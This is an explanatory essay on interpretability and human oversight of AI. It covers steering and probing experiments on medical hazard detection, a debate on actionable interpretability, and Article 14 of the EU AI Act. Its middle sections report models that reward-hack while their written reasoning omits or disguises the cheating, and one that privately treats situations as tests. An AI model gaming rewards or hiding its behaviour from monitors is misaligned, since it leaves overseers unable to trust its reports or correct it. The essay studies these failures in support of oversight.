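| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did more harm than good. It was no better than resetting concepts at random, and its best result came from switching the hazard concepts off, which should have made Steerling miss more hazards. The truthfulness vector helped, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a tenth of the strength that gave this result, it corrected five missed hazards and lost five correct detections. These counts leave out any false alarms the changes may have caused in harmless cases.

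One reason for the poor results may be that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it when writing its answer.

Basu and colleagues put the gap between what Qwen encodes and what it does at 53 percentage points, which is probably too high. They subtracted the share of hazards Qwen recognised from the probe's score for ranking pairs of cases, which is a different kind of measure. Their software also missed some good advice because it searched Qwen's answers for certain keywords. With better software, the share of hazards Qwen recognised rises from 45% to 73%.

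The test may also have been too easy. Two thirds of the cases the doctor wrote were hazards, compared with 6% of the real messages. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would score about 83%. The probe's 98.2% is well above that, but some of its success could still come from a shortcut much like the scanner mark, and it might do worse on ordinary messages from patients.

The negative result is also limited. Both models are small, and the researchers changed only the models' activity while the models were answering. Retraining might work better. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe to flag cases for a person to review. If Qwen advised routine care but the probe indicated a hazard, a nurse would look at the message. This seems to be the most promising idea in the study, though they didn't test whether it would improve decisions.

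### Does interpretability lead to action?

Orgad and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by whether it is *actionable*, meaning that it leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They ask how precisely a paper describes the action and how well the action has been tested.

Orgad and colleagues admit that much of the field does badly by this standard. Reviewers for a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough. In one comparison of ways to control language models, rewriting the prompt or training the model further often worked better than methods based on internals. Orgad and colleagues blame weak incentives as well as weak methods, because journals and conferences accept papers that demonstrate no practical use.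 Some researchers reply that curiosity is a good enough reason to study models, since nobody can predict which findings will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is valuable, but want the field to track what its findings make possible.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Orgad and colleagues consider a wider range of actions. Basu and colleagues tested one kind, correcting a model's answer as it is produced. Orgad and colleagues also count decisions about what to do with an answer, such as sending doubtful cases elsewhere. They cite a system that used uncertainty to decide which questions needed a more expensive model and matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost. Basu and colleagues propose the same kind of action when they suggest flagging cases for review.

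The case for interpretability is weakest for the people who receive the advice. Orgad and colleagues' main example is a system that combined GPT-4 with hand-written rules to extract clinical data, which radiologists could inspect and audit. They accept, citing Spillner and colleagues' study, that explanations don't reliably improve people's decisions. Most of the successes they describe involve developers, who can change the model or decide where to use it.

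### When written reasoning leaves out the cheating

Developers cannot rely on a language model's chain of thought to learn how the model works. The model's calculations take place in its activations, and training can change what the model writes without making the same change to what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

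If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and hacking rose by the same 26% as its signs, someone monitoring the reasoning would have seen 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end. That would have looked like an improvement, but hidden hacks would have risen from 11 to 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

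Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect from a different penalty, commonly used to discourage a model from straying too far from its earlier behaviour. A model trained with this penalty learned to hack while its chain of thought described solving the problem properly.

Written reasoning is still worth reading, because even at the end of Google's run it mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks. A chain of thought that describes cheating is good evidence of cheating, but one that doesn't is only weak evidence of honest work.

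### Translating activity into text

Another way to monitor a model is to translate its activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model being studied. One copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important lowers the score.

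This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They used the method to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention this. They supported these findings with other methods. Such cases matter when deciding whether to release a model, because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model may behave differently outside one.

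The descriptions can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. A bank could use them to check whether a language model had inferred an applicant's gender from her file. The bank would need a further test to find out whether the inference affected the recommendation, since a model can encode information without using it.

Anthropic has changed its research plans partly because of such tools. Its interpretability team used to concentrate on a complete account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it on its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough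 to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems.

Lindsey also says the need is urgent because written reasoning may be getting less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

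If specialists with full access to a model can't yet fully explain how it works, a bank can't expect its loan officers to. But the officers could still benefit from a monitor that specialists have built and tested.

### What Article 14 asks of people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

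| Point | What the person must be able to do | What this mostly takes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems | Knowledge of its failure pattern |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Knowledge of their own habits |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Knowledge of what the output means |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or override its output | Knowledge of the task and the case |
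| (e) | Interrupt it safely | A working stop button |

Point (a) doesn't require anyone to know how the model calculates its output. A loan officer could meet most of it with a short list of the kinds of applicant the model gets wrong. It also covers detecting and dealing with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which a probe's warnings could help with. The officer doesn't need to study the model's internals to use the list or the probe, though developers may need to study them to produce either one.

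Point (c) comes closest to requiring an explanation, since it mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available". But interpreting an output correctly is different from judging whether it is right. An officer interprets the score of 38 correctly if he knows that the cut-off is 50 and that the score isn't a 38% chance of repayment. He may still be unable to judge whether this applicant would repay.

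He needs to know that for point (d), which covers decisions "in any particular situation". The Act requires that he be able to override the model, but it doesn't specify how he should recognise when to do so. Points (a) to (c) may help, though the experiments give little reason to expect that an explanation alone will be enough. Point (b) has a similar weakness, because people can know about over-reliance and still over-rely, as the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan did.

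Article 14 requires verification in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must separately verify the result before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. A person can often do this by comparing two photographs, which isn't possible for a prediction about a loan.

Basu and colleagues argue that rules like these rest on the assumption that interpretability lets people correct errors. That reads slightly too much into Article 14, because a person can deal with an error by overriding the output or stopping the system, without repairing the model. They are more convincing when they recommend that regulators ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that transparency does.

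Regulators have some time to consider it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include credit scoring. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment for mostly buying time and making only cosmetic changes to the Act. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
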